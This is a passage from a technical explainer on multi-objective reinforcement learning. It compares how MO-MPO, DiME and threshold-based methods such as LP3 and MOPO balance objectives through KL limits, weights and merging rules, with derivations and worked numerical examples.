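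The critics use the stored action probabilities to learn from the buffer's older data with a method called Retrace. Retrace builds each critic's target from several consecutive steps and multiplies in a factor $\min(1, \pi_{\text{old}}/b)$ for each later action, where $b$ is that action's stored probability. Rewards that followed actions the current policy would rarely take therefore count for less.

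Solving every dual completely in each round would be wasteful, because Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that a few gradient steps were enough if they began from the previous round's temperature. That temperature is usually close to the new solution, since the policy and critics change little between rounds. After each gradient step, the algorithm corrects any temperature that is no longer positive.

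This shortcut weakens the exact invariance, because every temperature starts at 1 regardless of its objective's scale. In the example with objective 1 multiplied by 20, a temperature of 1 would put almost all the probability in $q_1$ on the action right. The divergence would be about 1.1, more than a hundred times the limit. Objective 1 would have too much influence until $\eta_1$ approached 172.

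How long this lasts depends on the optimiser. Adam, which is used here, takes steps of roughly the size of its learning rate, however steep the gradient. At the default rate of 0.0003, a temperature takes more than half a million steps to rise from 1 to 172. The problem should be smaller in the robot tasks, because critic networks usually start with outputs near zero and the temperatures can rise as the Q-values grow. Giving the temperatures a larger learning rate can also reduce it.

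### The on-policy variant

In one of the MO-MPO tasks, a simulated humanoid imitates motion-capture recordings, with five objectives for different aspects of the pose. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built their method for this task on V-MPO because it learned the task better. V-MPO is the on-policy variant of MPO, meaning that it learns only from data the current policy has just collected. They call the resulting method MO-V-MPO.

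V-MPO has no Q-function that it can query for actions the agent did not take. MO-V-MPO instead learns a state-value function $V_k$ for each objective and estimates the advantage of the chosen action from the next $T$ rewards:

$$A_k(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{\ell}\, r_k(s_{t+\ell},a_{t+\ell}) + \gamma^{T} V_k(s_{t+T}) - V_k(s_t)$$

This yields an advantage for only one action per state, which leaves nothing to compare within a state. MO-V-MPO therefore assigns weights to state-action pairs across the whole batch. With $p_{\text{old}}(s,a)$ as the distribution of pairs that the old policy produces, the improved distribution and its dual are

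$$q_k(s,a) \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(s,a)\,\exp\!\big(A_k(s,a)/\eta_k\big), \qquad g_k(\eta) = \eta\,\epsilon_k + \eta \log \sum_{s,a} p_{\text{old}}(s,a)\exp\!\big(A_k(s,a)/\eta\big)$$

and the KL limit applies to the joint distribution of states and actions.

In MO-V-MPO, the logarithm is outside the average over states, so the whole batch shares one normalising constant. MO-MPO normalises within each state, which cancels any amount shared by all the actions in that state. MO-V-MPO's normalisation does not cancel this amount, so the method subtracts $V_k$ from the returns. Otherwise, state-action pairs from states where every action does well would gain weight regardless of the action.

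Multiplying a reward by $c$ multiplies the returns, values and advantages by $c$, so the invariance proof also applies to MO-V-MPO. Like V-MPO, MO-V-MPO discards the lower half of the advantages in each batch, and multiplying by a positive constant does not change which half is lower. Suppose a batch of four equally likely pairs has advantages of 2, 1, −1 and −2 for some objective. MO-V-MPO keeps the first two, and a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If all the advantages are 20 times larger, a temperature of 20 gives the same weights.

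### Meeting the limits exactly

In single-objective MPO, not meeting the KL limit exactly only changes how far the policy moves in a round, but when each objective has its own limit, not meeting one exactly also changes the preference between objectives. In the three-action example, the policy favours up when the limit is 0.01 for both objectives. If the optimisation for objective 2 stopped at a divergence of 0.002, the average would match the table's last row, and the policy would favour right even though the engineer had set equal limits.

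MO-MPO can meet its limits because $q_k$ is a set of weights on sampled actions, with no network to restrict its shape. The only unknown in the formula is the temperature, which is found by solving a convex problem. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO instead adjust the parameters of a neural network. In the original MPO paper, Abdolmaleki and colleagues allowed for either approach. One option was to train a network to represent $q$, which leads to an algorithm similar to PPO and needs no separate projection step. The other was to keep $q$ as weights on samples and fit a network afterwards, which they noted makes a hard KL limit easier to enforce.

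If a network represents $q_k$, then $q_k$'s divergence from the old policy depends on all the network's parameters, and no formula gives the parameters that maximise $Q_k$ at a divergence of exactly $\epsilon_k$. Training may therefore stop short of the limit or overshoot it, by different amounts for different objectives. Each objective would also need its own network, which the MO-MPO paper describes as another obstacle to using many objectives.

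MO-MPO meets its KL limits exactly only if it fully solves the duals for the sampled states and actions. Taking a few gradient steps and sampling 20 actions per state gives an approximation. Random errors should largely average out over many rounds, but consistent errors in one direction are more serious. For example, if one critic's Q-values grow so quickly that its temperature keeps lagging behind, that objective has more influence than its limit allows.

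### Choosing the limits

Abdolmaleki and colleagues usually choose limits between 0.001 and 0.1. If two actions are equally likely, a limit of 0.001 lets the probability of the better one rise from 0.50 to about 0.52, and a limit of 0.1 lets it rise to about 0.72. If all objectives matter equally, they get the same limit. If the agent has a task to complete and penalties to avoid, the task's limit should be higher than the penalties' limits, or the agent may learn to do nothing. An objective with a limit of zero has no influence.

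Their own experiments used these settings:

| Task | KL limits |
|---|---|
| Arm inserting a peg | task 0.1, wrist force 0.05 |
| Humanoid running | task 0.1, action penalty 100 values from 0.000001 to 0.15 |
| Hand pressing a block or turning a dial | task 0.01, pain penalty 15 values from 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Hand orienting a peg | 0.01 each for touching, lifting and orienting |
| Humanoid imitating motion capture | 0.01 for all five objectives, then 0.001 for one objective at a time |

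Some of the penalty limits are above the task's limit because the aim was to produce policies for many different preferences. The highest penalty limit was 1.5 times the task's limit for both the humanoid and the hand, but the maximum penalty weight for scalarised MPO was six times as high for the hand as for the humanoid. This supports the claim that KL limits are easier to carry over from one task to another than weights, although two tasks are little evidence and the same team chose both ranges.

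Multiplying all the limits by the same moderate factor has little effect on the final policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a grid world in which an agent receives a reward of −1 for every time step and the more valuable treasures lie farther away. They set the time limit to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 and varied the treasure limit from half to one and a half times that value. Similar ratios between the two limits led to similar choices of treasure at all three values of the time limit.

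The common level of the limits still affects learning. High limits let the unreliable Q-values of early training change the policy a lot, which can destabilise learning. Low limits slow learning, because no improved distribution can differ much from the current policy.

Objectives with equal limits can also have unequal influence in individual states, because each limit applies to an average over states. Suppose the arm's task Q-values differ between actions by similar amounts everywhere, while the force Q-values differ only in the half of the states where the peg is near the hole. With limits of 0.01 for both, the task's distribution has a divergence of about 0.01 in every state. The force distribution has zero divergence in half the states and about 0.02 in the rest, so force influences the policy more than the task does near the hole. The engineer may want this, since force matters most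 there.

A limit sets how strongly an objective affects each update, but nobody knows before training how much force or energy the final policy will use. Anyone who needs a particular outcome therefore has to train several policies with different limits and compare them. Abdolmaleki and colleagues list this extra training as a limitation of their work.

### Thresholds on returns

The engineer can instead specify the outcome directly by setting thresholds, as C-MORL users do. In the three-action example, the agent goes up if it maximises objective 1 while earning at least 3 on objective 2. Multiplying objective 1's rewards by 20 does not change the best allowed policy. But if objective 2's rewards are multiplied by 20 and the threshold stays at 3, going right earns 20 on objective 2 and meets the threshold, so the agent goes right. The engineer can fix this by multiplying the threshold by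 20 too, which is simple if someone knows that the units have changed.

Choosing a threshold is a more serious difficulty. The MO-MPO paper points out that it is hard to know in advance how much actuator effort a robot will need for a task. A threshold that is too strict may leave no policy that satisfies it, and one that is too loose has no effect. Thresholds make the most sense for requirements that come from outside the learning problem, such as the real arm's safety limits on wrist force.

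*A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) presents Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel (LP3), a framework that treats the reward and each cost as separate objectives. While the policy trains, LP3 learns which preference over the objectives makes the policy satisfy the constraints. The engineer sets a threshold for acceptable cost, and the algorithm finds the preference that an MO-MPO user would have to find by trial. Lagrangian relaxation, which adjusts multipliers as C-MORL does, is a special case of the framework. Another algorithm in the framework learns a set of policies that satisfy constraints, for engineers who do not know the exact threshold beforehand.

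*Safe and Balanced* (2024) switches between objectives instead of learning a preference. Whenever the policy violates a constraint, the policy update follows that constraint's gradient. In the paper's own comparison on simulated robots, this method balanced reward and safety violations better than LP3.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) applies thresholds to human comparisons of language model answers. Its algorithm, MOPO (distinct from MO-MPO and MOPPO), learns from pairs of answers labelled with which answer is better on each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. It maximises the probability that the model's answer beats one from a comparison policy on the primary objective. For every other objective $k$, the corresponding probability $p_k$ must be at least $b_k$. The thresholds therefore lie between 0 and 1, and 0.5 means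 parity with the comparison policy. Because the data contain comparisons instead of scores, there is no reward scale to convert.

The solution resembles the MPO update. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the reference model, $p_1$ as the probability of winning on the primary objective and $\tau$ as a fixed coefficient on the KL divergence from the reference, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p_1(y) + \sum_{k>1}\lambda_k\,p_k(y)}{\tau}\Big)$$

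The exponent contains a weighted sum, but the algorithm chooses the weights. Each multiplier $\lambda_k$ rises while objective $k$ is below its threshold and falls while it is above. MOPO also has a KL limit, but unlike MO-MPO's, it is meant to prevent constraint violations caused by errors from a finite dataset. For each secondary objective, MOPO searches the distributions within that limit for a pessimistic estimate of $p_k$ and applies the threshold to this estimate.

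Agnihotri and colleagues found that suitable thresholds are unknown in practice, even when objectives share a scale from 0 to 1. They therefore reset each threshold at regular intervals to a user-chosen fraction of the level the policy had recently reached. With a fraction of 0.9, a policy at 0.60 gets a threshold of 0.54. If it then falls to 0.54, the next threshold is about 0.49. The rule slows the loss on an objective but doesn't set a permanent minimum.

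*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* tests MOPO on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, using separate reward models to score the model's answers for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness. MOPO's normalised scores were 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17, against 0.18, 0.07 and 0.20 for Rewards-in-Context, the strongest of the other methods. MOPO did not dominate Rewards-in-Context in this test because it scored slightly lower on harmlessness. A later version of the paper reports that MOPO does dominate the baselines on models with several billion parameters.

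## Merging the per-objective distributions into one policy

However many improved distributions the KL limits produce, the agent can follow only one policy. MO-MPO obtains it by fitting the policy network to all the $q_k$ at once. Abdolmaleki and colleagues minimise the plain sum of the divergences:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big] < \beta$$

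The sum has no weights because the limits $\epsilon_k$ already express the preference. The trust-region constraint caps the distance between the new network and the old one.

Suppose first that the policy can take any shape and that $\beta$ is too large to matter. Write $\bar q$ for the average of the $q_k$. In each state the sum then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{k=1}^N \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^N \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\bar q) + N\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,\pi)$$

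Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \bar q$. The best fit is therefore the average of the improved distributions.

A smaller $\beta$ shortens the step without changing its direction. The old policy enters the constraint in the same position as the $q_k$ in the sum, so it acts as one more distribution to average, with the constraint's Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ as its weight:

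$$\pi = \frac{N\,\bar q + \nu\,\pi_{\text{old}}}{N+\nu}$$

In the three-action problem, Abdolmaleki and colleagues set the trust-region limit $\beta$ to 0.001. From a uniform policy with limits of 0.01 for both objectives, the two distributions partly cancel, and the old policy's divergence from their average is only about 0.0002, well inside the trust region. If both objectives ranked the actions as objective 1 does, the divergence would be about 0.01, and the policy could move a little under a third of the way to the average. The trust region therefore restricts the update more when the objectives agree than when they conflict.

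If an objective's limit in MO-MPO is zero, its $q_k$ equals the old policy. The objective then doesn't affect the direction of the update, but its $q_k$ is still included in the average, which halves the step when there are two objectives.

### What happens with a Gaussian policy

The Gaussian that the network outputs in continuous control can't reproduce an arbitrary average. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that this restricts how well the policy can compromise between competing objectives. The closest Gaussian, in the order of KL divergence that the projection step uses, has the same mean and variance as $\bar q$. If $q_k$ has mean $m_k$ and variance $v_k$ along one action dimension, the fitted values are

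$$m = \frac1N\sum_k m_k, \qquad v = \frac1N\sum_k v_k + \frac1N\sum_k (m_k - m)^2$$

The last term measures the disagreement between the objectives, and it widens the policy. Suppose the old policy has mean 0 and variance 1, and objective 1's Q-value rises linearly with the action while objective 2's falls linearly. Each improved distribution is then the old Gaussian shifted by $\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}$. With both limits $\epsilon_k$ set to 0.1, the shifts are 0.45 in opposite directions, so the merged policy's mean stays at 0 and its variance rises to 1.2.

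The variance eventually stops growing, because Q-functions that peak at some action make each $q_k$ narrower than the old policy. Let the Q-values be $-(a-1)^2$ for objective 1 and $-(a+1)^2$ for objective 2, with the same limit $\epsilon$ for both. This narrowing balances the widening from the merge when the policy has mean 0 and variance $1-e^{-2\epsilon}$. The standard deviation is then 0.14 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 0.43 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. Linear scalarisation with equal weights gives the same mean, but its variance shrinks towards zero. Conflict between objectives therefore leaves lasting randomness in MO-MPO's actions, unless the robot executes only the mean action.

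The implementation slows these changes by putting separate trust regions on the mean and the covariance. In one dimension, the default limit of 0.001 on the mean lets it move about 0.045 standard deviations from the old policy, and the default limit of 0.00001 on the covariance lets the variance change by about 0.6 per cent. Abdolmaleki and colleagues keep the covariance limit tight to preserve exploration, since a policy stops trying other actions if it narrows early.

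Splitting the update has the side effect that even a single objective widens the policy while it moves the mean, because the algorithm fits the new covariance around the old mean. This widening stops once the mean reaches the best action, but the widening caused by disagreement between objectives persists.

### DiME puts the preference in the projection step

In MO-MPO, raising $\epsilon_k$ gives objective $k$ more influence, but it also lets unreliable Q-values move that objective's distribution further. DiME separates the two effects. Its improvement step treats all objectives equally, for instance by giving each the same KL limit. The preference enters afterwards, as weights $\alpha_k$ that are zero or more and sum to one:

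$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} \alpha_k\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

If the network is unrestricted, the solution is the weighted average $\sum_k \alpha_k q_k$. This is the mixture of experts in the algorithm's name, where each $q_k$ is an expert on one objective.

In the three-action example, with limits of 0.01 and a uniform starting policy, equal weights produce the same update as MO-MPO. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.28 for left, 0.37 for right and 0.34 for up. The improved distributions are the same in both cases, so one pair of temperatures works for every preference.

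Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that DiME's weights are easier to interpret than KL limits. A weight of 0.9 means that nine tenths of the target distribution comes from one objective. A weight of 1 recovers the single-objective algorithm, and a weight of 0 removes an objective instead of leaving a copy of the old policy in the average. KL limits don't sum to a fixed total, and their effect on the policy is not proportional to their size. However, an engineer can't tell from either a DiME weight or a KL limit how much force the trained arm will exert.

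The DiME paper's other claimed advantage is a free choice of improvement method. MO-MPO needs a method that meets each KL limit accurately, because the limits encode the preferences among objectives. DiME can use any method that produces an improved distribution for each objective. This matters for the paper's intended uses, which include auxiliary objectives such as keeping a policy close to a teacher. The teacher's action distribution can serve directly as $q_k$, with no Q-function or temperature. Averaging also works with recorded actions from a teacher whose action probabilities are unknown, because the projection step needs only samples to imitate.

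Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that DiME is scale-invariant only if the improvement step computes its temperatures from a KL limit. Suppose the engineer fixes both temperatures at 8.6, the values that meet a limit of 0.01 in the original units, and someone then multiplies objective 1's rewards by 20. The new $q_1$ assigns probability 0.91 to right. With equal weights, the merged policy assigns 0.59 to right and 0.22 to up, which was its most likely action before the rescaling.

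Averaging limits the distortion within one update, because $q_1$ contributes at most its share $\alpha_1$ of the target. With weights of 0.1/0.9, left narrowly remains the most likely action (0.35 against 0.34 for right). This cap on each objective's share is much weaker than scale invariance, and the distortion can build up over many updates.

### Averaging distributions or multiplying them

Linear scalarisation also merges the improved distributions, although its formula hides this. Raise each $q_k$ to the power $\alpha_k$, multiply the results and normalise. Because the weights sum to one, the factors of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ combine into a single one:

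$$\prod_k q_k(a|s)^{\alpha_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k\,Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\Big)$$

If all the objectives share one temperature, the right-hand side is the scalarised MPO update with weights $\alpha_k$. In that case, linear scalarisation takes a weighted product of the per-objective distributions, whereas DiME takes a weighted average.

Both rules minimise a weighted sum of KL divergences, but with the arguments in opposite orders. Ortega (2024), in *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, shows that the weighted average minimises $\sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p)$ over all distributions $p$, and that the normalised product minimises $\sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_k)$. The same choice arises when combining forecasts from several experts. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* scores a combined forecast by its KL divergence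 from the individual ones, and each rule is optimal for one order of the arguments.

Ortega interprets averaging the distributions as "or" and multiplying them as "and". Averaging suits alternative hypotheses, one of which is true, so an action can keep a substantial probability if just one distribution assigns it a high one. Multiplying suits constraints that must all hold, so a very low probability in one distribution can rule an action out.

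The table shows the practical difference in the three-action example after one update from a uniform policy, with equal weights and the same KL limit for both objectives. By symmetry, both objectives have the same expected reward, which was 2.667 under the old policy.

| KL limit | Merging rule | left | right | up | Expected reward on each objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | average | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.343 | 2.671 |
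| 0.01 | product | 0.327 | 0.327 | 0.346 | 2.673 |
| 0.385 | average | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.259 | 2.630 |
| 0.385 | product | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.452 | 2.726 |

At the tight limit the two rules almost agree, since for small changes both shift each action's log-probability by roughly the weighted sum of its advantages, each divided by its temperature. At the loose limit they differ, because each distribution strongly favours its own objective's best action, and the average keeps both of these actions likely at the expense of the compromise. The merged policy is then worse than the old one on both objectives, even though $q_1$ improves objective 1 and $q_2$ improves objective 2. In this example the average stops favouring the action *up* once the limits pass about 0.14, not far above the usual maximum of 0.1.

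The contrast is similar with Gaussians. Averaging the two distributions, which are shifted by 0.45 in opposite directions, gives a distribution with variance 1.2. Their product has mean 0 and keeps the variance at 1, so disagreement does not widen it.

Because the KL divergence is convex, the average of the per-objective distributions diverges from the old policy by at most $\sum_k \alpha_k\epsilon_k$. Their product, however, can move further from the old policy than any of its factors. Suppose the actions are left, right and up, and the old policy rarely chooses up. If objective 1's distribution gives right almost no probability and objective 2's gives left almost none, up can receive most of the probability in the product even when it is unlikely in both distributions. Scalarised MPO prevents such large changes by putting a KL limit on the final distribution.

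### Where the scale invariance comes from

The product formula above divides each objective's Q-function $Q_k$ by its own temperature $\eta_k$. If each temperature is solved from a KL limit, it scales in proportion to its Q-function, so rescaling a reward leaves $Q_k/\eta_k$ unchanged. The weighted sum of these ratios is therefore as scale-invariant as MO-MPO or DiME with solved temperatures.

The per-objective temperatures make the method invariant to reward scale, and this doesn't require averaging the distributions. An engineer could get the same invariance in scalarised MPO by solving one extra one-variable problem per objective to find its temperature, then dividing each Q-function by its temperature before adding them. A further KL limit on the combined distribution would preserve this invariance, because it applies one common temperature to a sum that is already independent of the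 reward scales.

MO-MPO uses a separate temperature for each objective and averages the distributions, while scalarised MPO uses a common temperature and multiplies them. The factor-of-20 test shows that MO-MPO as a whole is scale-invariant. Because the two methods differ in both respects, the test cannot show that merging distributions is better than adding suitably scaled Q-functions. A fair test of that would compare the two rules with the same solved temperatures.

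### One improvement event per objective

The inference view of MO-MPO, with its yes-or-no event for an improvement on each objective, also supplies a theoretical justification for averaging. Writing $R_k$ for objective $k$'s event, Abdolmaleki and colleagues ask which network parameters make it most probable that all the events occur. Treating the events as independent turns the joint probability into a sum of logarithms:

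$$\max_\theta\; \sum_{k=1}^N \log p_\theta(R_k=1) + \log p(\theta)$$

The last term is a prior that favours policies close to the old one. DiME's version multiplies each objective's log-probability by $\alpha_k$.

Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for problems with unobserved variables, handles this sum in two alternating steps. The unobserved variables here are the state and action behind each event. For any distribution $q_k$ over them,

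$$\log p_\theta(R_k=1) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_k}\!\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(R_k=1,s,a)}{q_k(s,a)}\Big]}_{\text{lower bound}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q_k\,\|\,p_\theta(s,a\,|\,R_k=1)\big)}_{\text{gap}}$$

The gap is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, which makes the other term a lower bound on the log-probability. The expectation step holds the policy fixed and chooses $q_k$ to close the gap. Since an event's probability after an action is proportional to $\exp(Q_k/\eta_k)$, this gives the usual $q_k$. The maximisation step holds the $q_k$ fixed and changes $\theta$ to raise the bounds. The only part of each bound that depends on $\theta$ is $\mathbb{E}_{q_k}[\log \pi_\theta(a|s)]$, so this is the projection step, where the prior serves as the trust region.

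The independence assumption leads to an average because it lets each objective's event have its own action. A policy that sometimes suits one objective and sometimes the other can then make both events probable. A robot, however, takes one action at a time. If the same action had to bring about all the improvements, its probability of success would be proportional to $\exp(\sum_k Q_k/\eta_k)$, and the expectation step would produce a single distribution from a sum of scaled Q-functions. Ortega's "or" and "and" correspond to these different assumptions about the events. The shared action seems more natural for an engineer who wants each movement of the arm to be both accurate and gentle.

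### Do DiME and linear scalarisation optimise the same objective?

The DiME paper also applies this framework to linear scalarisation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues conclude that linear scalarisation optimises the "exact same" objective as DiME, $\sum_k \alpha_k \log p_\theta(R_k=1)$, with one distribution $q$ shared by all the events instead of a separate $q_k$ for each. Both derivations do start from this objective, but the algorithms do not both optimise it.

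A shared $q$ has to stand in for several different distributions at once. Its total gap is $\sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_k)$, and by Ortega's result the normalised product makes this as small as possible. What remains is

$$-\log \sum_a \prod_k q_k(a|s)^{\alpha_k}$$

in each state, which is zero only if all the $q_k$ with positive weight are identical. In the three-action example with equal weights, the remaining gap is about 0.01 at a KL limit of 0.01 and 0.55 at a limit of 0.385. Separate distributions leave no gap at all.

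Expectation-maximisation depends on closing the gap between the lower bound and the objective. Once the bound touches the objective, any increase in the bound raises the objective by at least as much. If a gap remains, the maximisation step can raise the bound while the objective falls.

This happens in the example at the looser limit, where both temperatures are 1. The objective for a policy $\pi$ is then, up to a constant,

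$$\tfrac12\log\sum_a \pi(a)\,e^{Q_1(a)} + \tfrac12\log\sum_a \pi(a)\,e^{Q_2(a)}$$

The uniform policy scores 3.250. One DiME update, which takes the average, raises the score to 3.275, while one update with a shared distribution, which takes the product, lowers it to 3.210. As the table showed, expected rewards rise with the product and fall with the average, so the two algorithms improve different quantities here. Closing the gap makes DiME better at raising the probability of the imagined events, but does not guarantee a better trade-off between rewards.

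The temperatures weaken the claim further. They are part of the definition of $p(R_k=1|s,a)$, and DiME solves for them again at every iteration when it uses KL limits. The Q-functions also change with the policy. Each iteration therefore has a new objective, and increasing it need not increase the next one. The two algorithms also use different temperatures. In the example with the original rewards and limits of 0.01, DiME's temperatures are both 8.6, while scalarised MPO's is 1.7 because the two objectives partly cancel in the sum. The algorithms start from the same expression only if their temperatures are fixed and identical, and even then they can move the policy in opposite directions.

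### One network for many preferences

Each setting of weights or limits produces one policy, so comparing preferences takes many training runs. To avoid repeated training, Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggested conditioning the policy on the limits.

DiME's authors took that route with the weights. The policy network receives the vector of weights $\alpha$ as an extra input, alongside the state, and training covers many values of $\alpha$:

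$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_k(\cdot|s,\alpha)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s,\alpha)\big)\big]\Big]$$

The outer average is over randomly drawn weight vectors, and for each one the network learns to match the corresponding mixture. The improved distributions also depend on $\alpha$, because a policy that gives more weight to wrist force acts differently later and so earns different future rewards. The critics must therefore be conditioned on the preference. The rewards are the same for every preference, so an off-policy learner can reuse a stored transition for weights other than those that produced it.

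DiME suits a preference-conditioned policy because $\alpha$ enters the projection step as a multiplier and the KL limits stay the same for every preference. In a conditioned version of MO-MPO, each new preference would change the limits and so require different temperatures. Computing them is feasible because each dual has only one variable, but it adds a calculation for every preference in the batch. DiME can avoid this calculation by using one temperature per objective for all preferences, although each KL limit would then hold only on average across them.

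The engineer can try the arm with several values of $\alpha$ without retraining and choose the behaviour that looks best. However, one network has to represent the whole range of policies. If it is too small, or if training rarely samples values of $\alpha$ near the extremes, the policy for a given $\alpha$ may be worse than one trained for that value alone.

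## What a KL limit amounts to as a weight, and what it costs

KL limits and scalarisation weights both set how strongly each objective influences the policy. When policy changes are small, each can be converted into the other. Neither the MO-MPO paper nor the DiME paper gives the conversion, but it follows from their formulas in a few lines. It shows what an engineer gives up by replacing weights with limits.

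### The square-root relation

Let $\sigma_k$ be the spread of objective $k$'s Q-values, meaning their standard deviation across the current policy's actions in a state. With many states, average the variance over the states and take the root. If the temperature is high compared with this spread, the logarithm in the dual function is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\exp\!\big(Q_k(s,a)/\eta\big)\Big] \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}_s[V_k(s)]}{\eta} + \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\eta^2}$$

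The dual then becomes $\eta\,\epsilon_k + \mathbb{E}_s[V_k(s)] + \sigma_k^2/(2\eta)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the temperature, and the temperature gives the improved distribution:

$$\eta_k \approx \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}}, \qquad q_k(a|s) \approx \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\Big[1 + \sqrt{2\epsilon_k}\;\frac{A_k(s,a)}{\sigma_k}\Big]$$

Each objective therefore enters the update as its advantage divided by its spread $\sigma_k$ and multiplied by $\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}$. MO-MPO averages these distributions, so to a first approximation it takes a step on a weighted sum of the original Q-functions, with weights proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon_k}/\sigma_k$. DiME, with the same limit for every objective, uses weights proportional to $\alpha_k/\sigma_k$.

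In MO-MPO, an objective's influence scales with the square root of its KL limit, so a fivefold ratio between two limits gives only about a 2.2-fold ratio of influence. In the three-action example, where the two spreads are equal under a uniform policy, limits of 0.01 and 0.002 act like weights of 0.69 and 0.31. The first weight is just above the two-thirds at which right overtakes up. The peg-insertion arm had limits of 0.1 for the task and 0.05 for wrist force, so the task had about 1.4 times the influence of force. The usual range of limits, from 0.001 to 0.1, allows at most a tenfold ratio of influence. In DiME, influence is proportional to the weight, so weights of 5 and 1 give a fivefold ratio.

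The approximation is accurate for small limits and becomes less so as they grow. For objective 1 under a uniform policy, it gives a temperature of 8.8 at a limit of 0.01, where the exact value is 8.6. At 0.1, the default limit in both papers, it gives 2.8 instead of 2.5. The errors in the probabilities matter more. At 0.1, the approximation raises the probability of the action up by 0.040, about six times the true increase of 0.007. Its accuracy also depends on how the Q-values are distributed. For a Gaussian policy with Q-values that rise linearly with the action, the temperature formula is exact at any limit.

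### Implied weights move with the policy

In scalarised MPO the weights stay fixed at the values the engineer chose. The weights implied by a KL limit depend on $\sigma_k$, which depends on the current policy, so they change as the policy learns. The table shows these implied weights for the three-action example with equal limits, and its last two columns give the resulting weighted sums for right and up.

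| Policy (left, right, up) | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | Implied weights | right | up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 2.66 | 3.00 |
| left unavailable, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Under the uniform policy the weights are equal. In the second row their ratio is about 1.24:1 in favour of objective 1, although the limits and rewards are the same. The policy now rarely goes left, so most of the remaining variation is between right and up. Those two actions differ by 1 on objective 1 and by 2 on objective 2, so objective 1 has the smaller spread and gets the larger weight.

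Each MO-MPO update therefore has its own relative weighting of the objectives, and the engineer sets only one of the factors that determine it. As a result, MO-MPO does not maximise any weighted sum fixed in advance. The same holds for DiME with solved temperatures.

The exchange rate also depends on which actions are available. With all three actions and equal limits, the policy converges to up. If a mechanical fault makes left impossible, the weights are 2:1 when the policy chooses right and up with equal probability. At those weights the two actions have equal value, so the objectives' opposing effects on the policy cancel and a policy that starts at 50/50 stays there. Removing left changes the choice between right and up, even though the policy would not have converged to left. A weighted sum with fixed equal weights chooses up in both cases.

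### Information in the sizes of the rewards

The two-action case is an extreme example of what scale invariance discards. If going up earned 300 on objective 2 instead of 3, while going right still earned 1, MO-MPO with equal limits would still leave the policy at 50/50. With a single state and two actions, each improved distribution shifts probability towards the better action until it reaches its KL limit, so only which action is better matters, not by how much. This holds exactly, without the approximation.

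With many states, some of this information remains. All states share a temperature, so an objective still has more influence in states where its Q-values differ more. But the policy no longer reflects whether a typical choice matters a lot for one objective and hardly at all for the other.

This can produce odd behaviour late in training. Suppose the robot arm has learned to work gently, so the spread of its force Q-values has fallen from 5 to 0.05 while the task's spread has stayed the same. The force objective still has as much influence as before, so the implied weight on each newton, relative to task reward, has risen a hundredfold. The policy may then give up task reward for reductions in force too small to notice. Under a weighted sum, the influence of force would have faded as its spread shrank.

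If the units are meaningful, weights are the simplest choice. Limits can imitate a known exchange rate, but awkwardly. If the price of pollution credits doubles, the transport planner has to quadruple the limit on the pollution objective to double its influence, and this works only while the spreads stay the same.

### Noise in an objective with little at stake

An objective uses its whole KL limit even when its true values barely differ between actions. The temperature falls until the divergence reaches $\epsilon_k$, whether the differences in the critic's output are real or estimation errors.

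Suppose every action in the example earns exactly 5 on some objective, but the critic estimates 5.01 for right and 5.00 for left and up. With a KL limit of 0.01, the temperature drops to about 0.03, and the probability of right in the improved distribution rises from 0.33 to 0.40. Objective 1 raises it only to 0.385, even though right really earns 3 more than left on that objective. In scalarised MPO, an error of 0.01 would hardly affect the sum.

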